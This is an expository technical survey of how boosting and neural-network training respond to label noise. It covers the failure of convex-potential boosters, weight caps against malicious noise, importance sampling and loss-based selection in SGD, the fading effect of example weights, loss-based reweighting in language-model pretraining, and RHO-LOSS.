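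An example's weight is the steepness of φ at its score z. At z = −5, where the vote is badly wrong, AdaBoost's weight is about 148, while LogitBoost's and MadaBoost's are at most 1. But φ is convex in all these boosters, so its slope never gets shallower as z falls, and an example never loses weight because the vote has become more wrong about it.

The theorem is that for any convex potential and any noise rate between 0 and ½, there is a set of four examples that some weighted vote classifies correctly with a positive margin, but on which minimising the potential fails. Once random noise flips labels at that rate, the vote that minimises the potential gets two of the four wrong, which is no better than random guessing. More data doesn't help, because the proof assumes that each example appears with the right and the wrong label in exactly the expected proportions.

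Each of the four examples has two features, and each of the two base classifiers outputs one feature as a number between −1 and 1. The sign of the output is the prediction and its size is the confidence. All four true labels are +1. The table shows the examples for one choice of scale, with their scores after minimising AdaBoost's exponential loss at a noise rate of 10%. The minimising votes are about 1.27 for the first feature and 2.01 for the second.

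| Example | Copies | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| "Puller" | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| "Penalizer" | 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The first feature is positive in every row, so a vote on that feature alone is right on all four examples. Without noise, the booster can keep raising this vote, and the loss falls on every example. When noise is added, a tenth of the copies of the large-margin example are labeled −1, and their loss rises steeply as the vote grows. The vote that minimizes the loss across all copies of that example alone is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10.

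A vote of that size gives the other three examples scores of about 0.05. Nine tenths of their labels are still +1, so the loss would fall if their scores rose. The second feature is zero on the large-margin example, so a vote on it leaves that example's score unchanged. Each unit of this vote adds 0.25 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.05 from each penalizer's. The benefit from the puller outweighs the harm from the penalizers until both penalizers' scores are below zero, and they are then misclassified. The average loss is then 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the best vote on the first feature alone.

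The theorem fixes the noise rate first and then chooses the data set, so the data set can depend on the rate. At a noise rate of 0.1%, the minimising vote is right on all four examples in the table, but shrinking the small features to a fifth of their size makes it fail again. So for any noise rate above zero, boosting fails on some data set, though a little noise doesn't ruin it on all of them.

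Stopping early doesn't help either. Long and Servedio rotate the four points so that the bad solution lies along a single base classifier. The booster picks that classifier in its first round, reaches the minimum and stays there, so it makes the same two errors no matter when it stops.

Their longer version, *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2010), adds a result on L1 regularisation, which limits the total size of the votes. It uses a different data set, with a positive example at (2s, −s) and a slightly less common one at (−s, 2s), where s is very small. Equal votes on the two features would classify both correctly. But with limited votes all the scores are close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line, so the booster gains as much from raising a score that is already positive as from correcting a negative one. It puts all its votes on the first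 feature and misclassifies the second example, for an error rate of almost one half. The same argument works with no flipped labels, so this part of the theorem is about fixing the limit before seeing the data. Long and Servedio leave open whether a limit adapted to the data could help, though they doubt it.

Their proof needs base classifiers that express confidence. To see whether plain yes-or-no classifiers behave better, they built 100 data sets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 two-valued features, following the same pattern of large-margin examples, pullers and penalizers. A simple majority of the 21 features always gives the true label. After they flipped 10% of the labels and ran 100 rounds of boosting, AdaBoost's average training error was 33%. The gentler boosters did somewhat better, with 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, but the simple majority would be wrong on only about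 10% of the same noisy labels.

### Whether the loss is to blame

The theorem doesn't cover every booster. BrownBoost's potential, for instance, isn't convex. That alone doesn't prove it tolerates noise, but there are such proofs for other boosters. In *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, Kalai and Servedio (2005) analysed one that builds a branching program, which resembles a decision tree whose branches can merge again. Its error can get arbitrarily close to the noise rate. They also proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient booster can guarantee an error below the noise rate if it uses the weak learner as a black box. On Long and Servedio's four examples, an error rate below 25% means no errors, so the branching-program booster gets all of them right at any noise rate safely below 25%.

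*Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) traces the failure to the type of model. A weighted vote of fixed base classifiers is a linear separator, so changing one classifier's weight shifts the scores of all examples in fixed proportions. The booster therefore can't use the second feature to raise the puller's score without lowering the penalizers' scores.

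The ModaBoost algorithm can restrict each new vote to one region of the inputs. If the region is always the whole space, ModaBoost produces linear separators and does no better than a coin toss on Long and Servedio's data. With the squared loss, this happens within two rounds. If each region is a leaf of a tree, ModaBoost produces a decision tree, and its first step reaches the best possible prediction, even though the loss is still convex and the procedure is still boosting. At a noise rate of 10%, nine tenths of the recorded labels are +1, so the tree's root predicts +1 for every example, with an estimated probability of 0.9.

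That is an easy success, since all four examples are positive and a rule that ignored the inputs would do equally well. The preprint *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) gives a more general argument. If a share p of the examples in a leaf are truly positive, random flips change the share to η + (1 − 2η)p. With η at 10%, 70% becomes 66%. The new share is always on the same side of one half as the old one, so the leaf's majority label doesn't change. The preprint also shows that losses that treat the two classes differently don't repair the linear case. They fail on Long and Servedio's data as well, and with enough noise they can do worse than a coin toss.

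The two results don't conflict. Long and Servedio's theorem covers convex losses combined with linear votes, and its proof depends on the linear votes, as they note. A method free to choose any scores could give every example the same low confidence, so that every error would add the same loss. The reply keeps the convex loss and changes the model. Its published abstract says that neither losses nor algorithms are to blame, which seems too strong. The preprint warns against blaming the model alone, and suggests that keeping a linear separator may require giving up the convex loss.

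The reply also doesn't show that boosted trees are safe in practice. It assumes that the algorithm sees the whole distribution, with flipped labels in their exact proportions. In a finite data set, a leaf that contains a single example has the wrong majority label whenever that example's label was flipped. Dietterich's experiment used trees combined in a weighted vote, and boosting still did worse than bagging at 5% noise. A flexible model avoids the failure in Long and Servedio's data but can still fit individual wrong labels.

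### Malicious noise and the weight cap

Random label flips leave the true label in the majority everywhere, but an adversary can concentrate the corrupted examples where they do the most damage. In the standard model of malicious noise, the adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of the clean examples and the current state of the learning algorithm.

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that, for almost any family of rules, no learning method can reach an error of *a* if the malicious noise rate exceeds *a*/(1 + *a*). Suppose two candidate rules disagree on a fraction *a* of the clean examples. If the adversary adds equally many examples of the same kind with the opposite label, the data look the same under both rules, and no method can tell which is true. The added examples make up *a*/(1 + *a*) of the data. For an error of 10%, the limit on the noise rate is about 9.1%.

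The SmoothBoost algorithm in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) limits how much an adversary can gain from the reweighting itself. Unlike AdaBoost, it caps each example's share of the total weight at 1/(κm), where m is the number of examples and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the trainer picks. If a share c of the examples is corrupted, those examples together hold at most c/κ of the weight. With 5% corrupted and κ at 0.2, they hold at most 25%.

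SmoothBoost keeps a running total for each example, which rises when a classifier gets the example right by more than a target margin and falls otherwise. While the total is negative, the example's raw weight is 1, however far the total falls. When the total is positive, the raw weight shrinks exponentially as the total grows. The algorithm divides each raw weight by their sum to get the example's final weight, and it stops as soon as the average raw weight drops below κ. Until then, the raw weights of the m examples sum to at least κm, so no example's final weight can exceed 1/(κm).

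The stopping rule also limits the final error. Every example that the final vote gets wrong has a raw weight of 1, and the average raw weight is below κ when training stops, so the vote is wrong on fewer than κm examples. Raising κ lowers the limit on each example's weight, which weakens the corrupted examples, but it also allows the vote to miss more of the recorded labels. With κ at 0.2 and 5% of the data corrupted, all the errors might fall on clean examples, and the vote could then be wrong on up to 21% of those.

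The amount of corruption that boosting can tolerate depends on the weak learner. Suppose some classifier always has an edge of γ on the clean examples and, in the worst case, misclassifies every corrupted one. If the corrupted examples hold a share w of the weight, the classifier's overall edge is (1 − w)(½ + γ) − ½, which is positive only if w is less than γ/(½ + γ). SmoothBoost guarantees that w is at most c/κ, where c is the corrupted share of the examples, so κ has to be larger than c(½ + γ)/γ. For an edge of 0.1, κ must be more than six times c, so with 5% of examples corrupted, the trainer would have to set κ above 0.3. To keep κ at 0.2, the weak learner would need an edge of more than 1/6 on the clean examples.

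The cap also slows training. With an edge of 0.1 and κ at 0.2, Servedio's bound is 1,054 rounds, whereas AdaBoost's training error falls below 20% within 81. With κ at 0.01, the bound is about 21,000 rounds, whereas AdaBoost's error falls below 1% within 231.

Servedio proves a full guarantee for linear rules whose clean examples all keep some distance from the boundary. The tolerable noise rate is proportional to the target error times the relative distance, which is that distance divided by the largest possible score. The constants in the proof are so small that a target error of 20% and a relative distance of 0.2 allow a malicious noise rate of only 0.125%, while Kearns and Li's limit for the same error is 16.7%. But Servedio also shows that the cap can't be much lower. A booster with a cap 64 times lower and the same final error could learn some simple rules at noise rates above Kearns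 and Li's limit, which is impossible.

MadaBoost has a similar cap, but Long and Servedio's theorem still applies to its loss. How much noise a cap can tolerate depends on the edge, and the data in the theorem can be chosen to make the edge tiny. In the four-example table, the margin of 0.05 guarantees an edge of only 0.025. By the calculation above, the corrupted examples must then hold less than 4.8% of the weight. At a noise rate of 10%, they hold more than twice that before boosting begins.

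Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) combined capped weights with a step that removes outliers before boosting. For some well-behaved input distributions, the resulting algorithm quickly learns linear rules even when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong, but it tolerates much less noise than earlier, far slower methods.

### Boosting without assumptions about the labels

Agnostic boosting makes no assumption about where the labels come from. It aims for a classifier that matches the recorded labels almost as well as the best rule in some reference class. The ordinary weak-learning assumption is too strong here, because with noisy data there can be weightings on which no classifier beats chance. Agnostic weak learners only have to achieve a set fraction of the best rule's advantage over chance, minus a small allowance. In *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic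 Learning*, Gavinsky (2003) used capped weights for this problem. His algorithm was the first smooth booster that could also adapt to how far its weak classifiers beat chance. He also derived a lower bound on the final error and showed that his algorithm comes within a constant factor of it.

Recent work has focused mostly on how many examples agnostic boosting needs. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) gives an algorithm that works whenever the weak learner's fraction exceeds its allowance, which is the minimal requirement. Its bound improves as the best rule's error falls, so the same result covers both noisy and noise-free data. According to *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026), da Cunha and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the number of examples and gave an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors but is not efficient. The 2026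 paper gives the first algorithm that needs nearly as few examples and runs in time polynomial in the sample size when the problem's other parameters are fixed.

A classifier that matches the recorded labels almost as well as the best rule can have a low or a much higher true error, depending on how the labels came to be wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and a classifier disagrees with 6% of the recorded labels. If the wrong labels in a two-class problem are random flips, the measured error is 0.05 + 0.9 times the true error, so the true error is only about 1.1%. If an adversary chose which labels to change, the true error could be as high as 11%, because the classifier may have learned all the wrong labels, which are 5% of the examples, and disagreed with correct labels on another 6%.

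## Sampling and weighting by loss in neural networks

Boosting responds to errors by adding another classifier, whereas a neural network is a single model whose parameters change a little at a time, usually through stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD draws a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient of each one's loss, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise that loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way against the average gradient. To make errors guide this process, a trainer can change which examples enter the batch or how much each gradient counts toward the average.

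People often confuse importance sampling with biased selection. Importance sampling draws some examples more often but scales down their gradients to compensate, so the network still minimises the average loss over all the examples. Biased selection doesn't scale the gradients to compensate, so the network minimises a different objective. If a mislabelled example is drawn ten times as often, importance sampling gives it a tenth of the effect each time, which keeps its total influence the same, while biased selection increases its influence.

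### Importance sampling

Suppose SGD draws example i of N with probability p_i. Importance sampling multiplies that example's gradient g_i by 1/(N p_i). The average update is then the sum over i of p_i · g_i/(N p_i), which equals the ordinary average gradient as long as every p_i is above zero.

The probabilities do affect how widely the updates scatter around that average. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, measure a step's progress by the expected reduction in squared distance to the best parameters. Two of the three terms in this reduction depend only on the average gradient, and the third subtracts the squared step size times the variance of the update. If two sampling rules have the same average, the one with less variance makes faster progress.

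The variance is lowest when each p_i is proportional to the length of the gradient, ‖g_i‖. The scaled gradient has length ‖g_i‖/(N p_i), so its average length is the sum of p_i · ‖g_i‖/(N p_i), which equals the plain average of the ‖g_i‖ whatever the probabilities are. The variance depends on the average *squared* length, which is never less than the square of the average length and equals it only when all the scaled gradients have the same length, as they do when p_i is proportional to ‖g_i‖. *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* (Alain, Lamb and colleagues, 2015) gives the minimum variance as the square of the average gradient length minus the squared length of the average gradient.

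Take a model with one parameter and three examples whose gradients are 1, −2 and 7.

| Example | Gradient | Probability | Multiplier | Scaled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| B | −2 | 0.2 | 1.67 | −3.33 |
| C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 3.33 |

The average gradient is 2. With uniform sampling, the average squared gradient is 18, so the variance is 18 − 4 = 14. With the probabilities in the table, every scaled gradient has length 3.33, the average is still 2, and the variance is 11.1 − 4 = 7.1, about half. If the trainer used these probabilities without the multipliers, the average update would be 4.6, mostly because of C.

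Computing the length of each example's gradient takes extra work, because training software normally computes one combined gradient for a batch. Alain and colleagues used a group of machines solely to compute these lengths while another machine trained the network. The lengths were always slightly out of date, but in all their experiments the variance was still lower than with uniform sampling, though higher than the ideal.

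Katharopoulos and Fleuret replaced the gradient's length with an upper bound that depends mainly on the network's output layer. Computing the bound requires a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, but no backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as long. Their algorithm scores B random examples and trains on b of them, which takes as long as B + 3b forward passes. Training on an ordinary batch τ times as large as b takes as long as 3τb forward passes. With B = 300 and b = 100, sampling is sure to be worthwhile only if it reduces the variance as much as doubling the batch would. For the three gradients above, their cautious estimate of τ is 1.6, below the required 2. Gradients also have similar lengths early in training, so the algorithm samples uniformly until τ is high enough. On the image and sequence tasks of the time, it lowered test errors by 5%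 to 17% in relative terms for the same training time.

Using the loss itself as the score would take less computation. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) proposed this because examples with higher losses also have longer gradients, but Katharopoulos and Fleuret later judged the loss a rather poor approximation of gradient length. With cross-entropy, for example, if the probability of the recorded label drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the derivative with respect to Δ, the score gap from the first section, only goes from 0.99 to 0.9999. Sampling by loss would therefore draw an example with probability 0.0001 twice as often as one with probability 0.01, for almost no gain. This wastes computation but doesn't change the objective, as long as the trainer keeps the 1/(N p_i) scaling.

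### Biased selection

Online hard example mining was designed for object detection, where one image contains many candidate regions, most of them plain background. The network computes the loss on every candidate, then trains on the average of the k highest losses, giving all other candidates zero weight.

Focal loss, also from object detection, keeps all the examples but multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for the recorded label and γ is a number the trainer chooses. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.1² = 0.01, and one at p = 0.3 gets 0.7² = 0.49. The easier example's loss falls from 0.105 to 0.00105 and the harder one's from 1.20 to 0.59, so the harder example's loss goes from about 11 times the easier one's to about 560 times.

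Gradients show the effect of focal loss more clearly. With ordinary cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to Δ has size 0.1 for the easier example and 0.7 for the harder one. Focal loss cuts the first to about 0.003 but leaves the second almost unchanged, at about 0.697. When the network gives a mislabelled example's assigned label a low probability, that example's share of the total gradient grows, mainly because the gradients of easy examples shrink. At p = 0.01, its own gradient rises only from 0.99 to about 1.06.

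A trainer can also multiply each example's gradient by its current loss. Since the gradient of ½ℓ² is ℓ times the gradient of ℓ, this amounts to minimising the squared losses. *Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling* (2025) proves that an idealised continuous-time version converges at a faster rate than unweighted gradient descent.

Selective-Backprop, from *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (2019), saves time by skipping the backward pass on most low-loss examples. It trains on an example with probability F^β, where F is the share of recent losses that are no higher than the example's own. With β = 2, an example with the median loss has a 25% chance of being used, and one at the 90th percentile has an 81% chance. In the paper's tests, it reached its target error up to 3.5 times as fast as ordinary SGD and up to 1.8 times as fast as Katharopoulos and Fleuret's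 sampling. Skipping more examples made training faster but could raise the final error. Loss-based selection can fail badly under label noise, but Selective-Backprop's test error stayed similar to that of ordinary training when 1% or 10% of the labels were shuffled.

For most of these methods it is hard to say what the network ends up minimising, because the selection changes along with the model. Kawaguchi and Lu (2019), in *Ordered SGD*, worked it out for a simple rule that draws a random batch of s examples and trains only on the q with the highest losses. Suppose we rank all n examples by their current loss, so that L₍₁₎ is the highest, and let γ_j be the chance that the example ranked j makes it into the top q of a random batch. Apart from any regularisation term, Ordered SGD minimises

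L_q = (1/q)(γ₁L₍₁₎ + γ₂L₍₂₎ + … + γ_n L₍ₙ₎).

With three examples, batches of two and q = 1, Ordered SGD picks the highest-loss example in two thirds of batches and the second-highest in the remaining third. It never picks the third. The objective is therefore ⅔L₍₁₎ + ⅓L₍₂₎. If the task is to predict 0, 1 and 5 with a single number under squared loss, ordinary training settles on their mean, 2, while Ordered SGD's objective is lowest at 2.5, halfway between the extremes. If the 5 is a recording mistake, Ordered SGD's prediction is therefore closer to the mistaken value.

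Under this rule, an example's average weight is at most s/q times its ordinary weight. SmoothBoost has the same kind of cap, with κ in place of q/s. When q is a sixteenth of the batch, mislabelled examples that make up 1% of the data can receive up to 16% of the weight.

Kawaguchi and Lu prove convergence for L_q, not for the average loss. If the losses are convex with bounded slopes, and the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the gap to the lowest possible L_q also shrinks like 1/√t, ignoring logarithmic factors, so cutting the gap to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as many steps. For weakly convex losses, which become convex when a quadratic term is added, they prove only that the algorithm approaches a point where the objective is nearly flat. This result covers networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but not networks with ReLU, which has a kink at zero and was used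 in their own test networks.

In the Ordered SGD experiments, q started at the full batch size and fell in stages to a sixteenth of it as training accuracy rose to 99.5%. Ordered SGD had a lower average test error than ordinary SGD in all 18 combinations of data set, model and data augmentation. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the error fell from 8.08% to 7.04%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it fell from 8.07% to 8.03% without augmentation, which is well within the variation between runs. With the learning rate tuned to favour ordinary SGD, the improvement was smaller, from 6.94% to 6.46%. Ordered SGD often had a higher average training loss, as expected, because it has a different objective.

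### When weights lose their effect

All this assumes that changing the weights changes the final model. In a network large enough to fit every training example, it may not.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights had a strong effect on how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of 17 models with different class weights agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models with the same class weights but different random starting points. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning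 on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and got consistent results.

The effect of example weights can fade during training because of the shape of the loss. If a network classifies an example correctly with a large score gap z, its cross-entropy loss is about e^(−z). Multiplying that by a weight k gives e^(−(z − ln k)), which is the same as subtracting ln k from the gap. For k = 256, the shift is about 5.5, which is large when z is 6. But a network that fits all its examples can keep lowering the loss by scaling up every score, and once z is 100, a shift of 5.5 hardly matters. The decision boundary of a linear classifier then approaches the one with the largest geometric margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formalises this fading effect and extends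 the analysis to weights that are optimised along with the model.

Byrd and Lipton's weights were fixed in advance. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, allow the weights to change at every step, so their analysis includes error-driven methods. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Their simplest theorem concerns a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. The gradient for each example is a multiple of its input vector, so however the weights change, the parameters can only move from their starting point by a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so every scheme that drives the training error to zero from that starting point reaches the same parameters.

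For instance, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the labels are 1 and 0, and the parameters start at zero. After any number of updates, the parameters have the form u(1, 0, 1) + v(0, 1, 1) = (u, v, u + v). Fitting the labels requires 2u + v = 1 and u + 2v = 0, so u = ⅔ and v = −⅓. The example weights appear in neither equation, so they affect the path and speed of training but not its endpoint, (⅔, −⅓, ⅓).

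Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, provided that each example's weight converges to a positive value and the learning rate is small. The difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions then shrinks to zero as the width grows. For classification with the logistic loss, they prove that linear models converge to the maximum-margin classifier, whatever the positive limits of the weights. The methods they cover include most schemes that reweight whole groups.

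The proofs hold only for a model that can fit every training example and is trained for a long time. If a model is too small to fit every example, the weights affect which ones it gets wrong. Label noise doesn't necessarily restore the weights' effect, because a large network can fit the wrong labels too. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the weights still had little effect by the end of training.

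Stopping training early preserves the effect of the weights, and practitioners often do stop early. They usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, whereas in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the effect of the strongest weights took over 100 passes to fade. But Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on real applications in which reweighting with early stopping did not do significantly better than unweighted training.

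L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also preserves the effect of the example weights because it stops the scores from growing without limit. The penalty has little effect, however, unless it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. With squared loss, if a wide network's training error still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most the order of √ε. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect of the weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, partly restored it, for reasons they could not identify.

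When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and giving the remaining examples more weight didn't undo the shift.

Changing the loss can also avoid the problem. Zhai and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal to replace the exponential tail of the logistic loss with a polynomial one, so that for large z the loss falls roughly like 1/z^α. A weight k then has the same effect as dividing the score by k^(1/α). With α = 2, an example of weight 16 needs four times the score of an unweighted example to reach the same loss, however large the scores become. With this loss, the final solution for a linear classifier depends on the weights. Other proposals adjust the network's scores separately for each class. Adding a constant to the scores fails in the long run for the same reason as ln k, but multiplying them by a constant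 changes the final classifier.

### Loss-based weights in language-model pretraining

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. Pretraining usually shows the model each text only once, so methods that remember an example's past losses are of little use. But a model that sees each text once is far from fitting the whole corpus, so there is less reason to expect the weights to fade.

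Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, compute the weights afresh in each batch. They rescale the losses so that the normalised loss h runs from −1 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, turn h into a score s, and give each text a weight proportional to e^(s/r). The number r starts high, which makes the weights nearly equal, and falls during training. They tested three scores:

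- LinUpper uses s = min(h + 1, 1). The score rises with the loss up to the midpoint of the range and then stays flat.
- Quadratic uses s = 1 − h², which favours medium losses.
- Extremes uses s = |h|, which favours the highest and lowest losses.

LinUpper did best. With r = 1, it gives a text whose loss is at or above the midpoint about 2.7 times the weight of the easiest text in the batch. An outlier with a very high loss gets no more weight than a moderately hard text, so the rule works mainly by reducing the weight of easy texts.

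Sow and colleagues' convergence theorem bounds the remaining error by the usual term for gradient descent plus an extra term, which is negative when texts with larger loss gaps get more weight. A text's loss gap is its current loss minus its loss at the best parameters. The theorem requires that no text get more than twice its uniform weight. The best rule under this bound gives double weight to the harder half of the data and none to the easier half, but they say this performs poorly in practice. They therefore add a penalty for departing from uniform weights, which leads to a rule close to LinUpper.

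The theory fits pretraining only loosely. It assumes convex losses (the appendix has a non-convex version) and a single set of parameters that minimises the loss on every text. A model that reads a web-scale corpus once doesn't get close to such parameters. LinUpper also weights texts by their loss instead of the gap between that loss and the lowest achievable one. It therefore gives full weight to a list of random passwords, whose loss is high but will never fall much.

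On models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens, LinUpper raised average accuracy over 19 tasks from 46.6% to 47.6%. With 7 billion parameters and 175 billion tokens, the average rose from 49.8% to 51.1%, with gains on 14 of the 19 tasks. LinUpper adds almost no computation, because the forward pass already produces the losses.

Tests on smaller models show which sources of text a model predicts less well when its training examples are reweighted. Sow and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on text from seven sources and measured its loss on new text from each.

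| Source | Uniform weights | LinUpper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 4.27 | 4.20 | −0.07 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 4.22 | 4.15 | −0.07 |
| Books | 4.02 | 3.96 | −0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.85 | −0.03 |
| StackExchange | 2.49 | 2.50 | +0.01 |
| Arxiv | 2.34 | 2.34 | 0 |
| GitHub (code) | 1.66 | 1.72 | +0.06 |

The sources with the highest losses improved, while GitHub, which had the lowest loss, got worse. GitHub also got worse at both smaller sizes. Code is more predictable than prose, so a rule that gives less weight to low-loss examples in a mixed batch will tend to give less weight to code.

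In later work, *ToReMi* (2025) bases a text's weight on its topic as well as on how training on it is going. ADAPT, from *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training*, replaces the loss with a measure of quality based on similarity. According to *DataFlex* (2026), ADAPT compares each training text with a set of validation examples.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, instead give more weight to domains with low losses. Their method, LARE, weights each domain, such as mathematics or general knowledge, in proportion to one over the square root of its average loss. Each domain's share of the data stays fixed, and the only added work is keeping running averages of the losses.

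LARE was tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general text for each token of mathematics. It gave mathematics about 2.3 times the weight of general text, which implies that the loss on mathematics was roughly a fifth of the loss on general text. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 39.8% on GSM8K, the school maths problems from the first section, and from 31.4% to 32.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. In a longer run of 240 billion tokens that included code, LARE beat equal weights on all five tests, by 17 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on HumanEval, a programming test. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, and the MMLU gains are under one point.

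Sow's and Li's methods rest on different assumptions about high loss. Sow and colleagues' theorem assumes that the model can eventually remove the loss, so it can learn the most from high-loss texts. Li and colleagues derive their square root from a classifier whose labels are randomly flipped. In that setting, the loss that remains at the best parameters is irreducible and makes the gradients noisier, so high-loss domains should get less weight. Real text contains both kinds of loss. Because LARE weights whole domains and LinUpper weights single texts, a trainer could in principle give more weight to low-loss domains and, within each domain, to high-loss texts.

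## Separating hard examples from wrong labels

Two early studies measured how much harm wrong labels do to loss-based selection on image data, and later work has mostly confirmed their results.

Hu and colleagues gave random labels to 25% or 50% of the training images in CIFAR-10. One random label in ten is right by chance, so 22.5% or 45% were actually wrong. They compared ordinary SGD with Selective-Backprop and with a loss-based version of Katharopoulos and Fleuret's sampling. The table shows each method's lowest test error. The speed-ups in brackets compare how many examples each method backpropagated before its error fell to 1.2 times SGD's lowest error.

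| Method | Clean labels | 25% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 4.3% | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| Selective-Backprop, half the examples | 4.3% (2.0×) | 9.0% (2.0×) | 14.7% (1.5×) |
| Selective-Backprop, a third | 4.4% (3.0×) | 12.3% (never) | 33.7% (never) |
| Sampling by loss, at most a third | 4.8% (1.7×) | 8.7% (1.0×) | 13.2% (1.0×) |

On clean labels, training on a third of the examples was three times as fast as ordinary SGD and almost as accurate. With half the labels randomised, it had two and a half times the error. Sampling by loss barely reduced accuracy but saved no time. Hu and colleagues think this is because the algorithm switches off when it isn't guaranteed to reduce the variance.

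One version of Selective-Backprop ranks examples by entropy instead of loss. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes, whatever the recorded label is. With half the labels randomised, this version was twice as fast as ordinary SGD. It did slightly worse than ranking by loss when half the images were replaced with random pixels instead.

Mindermann and colleagues tested a stricter rule that trains only on the tenth of each batch with the highest loss. With 10% of the labels wrong, a batch of 320 candidates contains about 32 mislabeled examples, enough to fill all 32 training spots. Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28%, compared with 85% for uniform sampling. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it was 4%, compared with 50%.

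Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, explain these failures with two results. The first applies to samplers that draw examples in proportion to a score. Mislabeled examples get a share of the draws equal to their share of the data times the ratio of their mean score to the overall mean. For example, if the score is the loss, and 5% of examples are mislabeled and have four times the average loss, they get 20% of the draws.

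The other result applies when a trainer keeps only the highest-scoring fraction α of the data. It uses the AUROC, the probability that a random mislabelled example scores higher than a random correctly labelled one. If the AUROC is at least 1 − α(1 − α), the kept data have at least as large a share of wrong labels as the full set. For α = ¼, the threshold is about 0.81 at any noise rate. On CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the labels wrong, the loss of one briefly trained network had an AUROC of 0.93.

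Loss-based methods also keep selecting the same mislabeled examples, as *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) found on CIFAR-100 with 20% label noise.

Horváth and colleagues tested importance sampling by gradient length, with the multipliers that keep the average update unbiased. With 10% of labels flipped at random, it drew mislabelled images 5.9 times as often as uniform sampling did, yet it reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for uniform sampling. But when they put the wrong labels on the images with the longest gradients, accuracy ended at 10%, which is chance. Correcting for the sampling rate can therefore be enough when labelling mistakes are random, but it does not protect against mistakes on influential examples.

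### Subtracting the loss that learning can't remove

Mindermann and colleagues address this problem with reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS). It subtracts each example's irreducible loss, estimated by a reference model that has never trained on that example, from the current model's loss on that example.

1. Set aside some data and train a small reference model on it.
2. Compute the reference model's loss on every training example once, and store it.
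3. At each step, draw a large random batch and compute the current model's losses.
4. Subtract the stored losses, and train on the tenth of the batch with the largest differences.

The difference estimates what is left to learn. For three examples, the probabilities of the recorded label might be as follows.

| Example | Current model | Current loss | Reference model | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
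|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Hard but sound | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.79 |
| Mislabelled | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.69 |

The mislabelled example ranks first by current loss. The hard example moves ahead of it when ranked by reducible loss, because the reference model learned from other data that the hard example's label is plausible. Both rules rank the example the model has already learned last.

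The subtraction approximates how much adding an example to the training data would raise the log-probability of the held-out labels, which a trainer could use to pick the most helpful example. By Bayes' rule, this increase equals the amount by which adding the held-out set would raise the log-probability of the example's own label. That amount is the example's loss under a model trained on the data so far, minus its loss under a model trained on those data and the held-out set together.

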